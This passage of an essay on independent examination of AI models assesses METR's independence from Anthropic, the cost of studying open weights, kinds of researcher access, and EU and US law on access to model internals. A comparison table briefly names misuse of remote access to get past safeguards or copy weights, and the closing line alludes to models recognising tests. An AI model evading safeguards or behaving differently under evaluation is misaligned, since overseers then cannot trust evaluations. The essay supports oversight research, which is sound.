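There is no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI chose this way. Even Mowshowitz, who is critical of OpenAI's terms, calls the partners credible. But the public has to trust that the companies acted in good faith, and outside examination is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

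Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Anthropic can end METR's role whenever it likes, and METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. During the Anthropic study, one METR team member received and declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

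This criticism is right about METR's formal powers but understates its usefulness, since METR published conclusions less favourable than Anthropic's own. The comparison with accountants also shows that premise 2 is too strong. Companies generally choose their own financial auditors, and the system works tolerably well because the law specifies who qualifies, what auditors must be able to see and what they must report. The AI assessors have to negotiate all of this with the company they are assessing.

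Premise 3 is true of the current arrangements, in which access depends on the company's consent, but a regulator could choose the examiners instead. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, about a month before it announced METR's new access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its model evaluations. METR did 12 in partnership with the developer, and the three it did without any company involvement were all of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their weights.

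### Who can afford to look

The usual reply to premise 4 is that examining a large model takes expensive hardware. Loading Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision requires at least 11 high-end chips, and processing the longest texts it accepts brings this to 12, or about $300,000 worth. Solaiman and colleagues put the memory for fully retraining it at 3.25 terabytes. At 80 gigabytes per chip and $25,000 each, that comes to

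3,250 / 80 ≈ 41 chips, costing about $1 million

Renting computing power is cheaper than buying it, and many interpretability experiments don't require retraining. But AI companies hold most of the computing power, so publishing weights can still leave the largest models accessible mainly to people who already have influence.

This reply weakens premise 4 but doesn't reverse it. A researcher can go to another cloud provider if the first one refuses, or wait for prices to fall, whereas only Anthropic can let someone study Claude's internals. Cost is a barrier to inspection, but it doesn't let the developer suppress an unwelcome result.

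Access to a model isn't the same as control over it. *Democratising AI* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, distinguishes between wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its profits and wider influence over decisions about it. Open weights help with the first two, but they give the public no say in whether a company trains the next model or releases it. Ai2 notes that American researchers increasingly rely on capable open models from abroad. Those researchers depend on foreign companies continuing to publish their models.

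The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because the people in premise 1 include those whom attackers could harm with the weights. They have an interest in not being hacked as well as in independent examination. The argument gives them a strong claim to examiners whom the developer can't choose or silence, but for a model as dangerous as GLM-5.3, the law could provide for such examiners without a public release.

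The main kinds of access compare as follows:

| | Who may look | What they see | What they may publish | Can access end? | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | The released model's weights and activations | Anything | No | Anything people can adapt the model to do |
| Gated download | People whom the developer or host approves | The same | Whatever the terms allow | Not reliably, once they have the files | The same, if an approved user misuses or leaks the files |
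| Remote white-box access | People whom the service accepts | Activations, within set limits | Whatever the terms allow | Yes | Finding ways past safeguards, or copying weights piece by piece |
| Embedded assessors | A few people from organisations the developer picks | Agreed models, records and staff, sometimes internals | Reports, after redactions | Yes | Leaking trade secrets or security weaknesses |

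Of the options in the table, remote white-box access is the best compromise for interpretability. It could serve hundreds of researchers instead of a handful, and they could repeat one another's experiments on the same closed model. Yet embedded assessors received most of the attention in 2026.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving outsiders a right to look inside a closed model. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or when documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies with the law. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, and can fine a developer that refuses access.

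That wording probably covers activations, though it doesn't mention them. But the power belongs to the Commission, so independent researchers can't use it. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, has a more useful procedure. It lets national regulators, rather than the platforms, approve researchers who want data from very large online platforms. The law doesn't cover the internals of AI models, but lawmakers could copy the procedure.

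As of early December 2026, no US federal law required developers to open their models' internals to outside researchers. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Under a pledge, the company chooses the auditor and sets the terms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

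Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law. That still fairly describes access to model internals. A researcher who wants to study how Claude recognises a test can ask Anthropic for access, but has no legal right to an answer.
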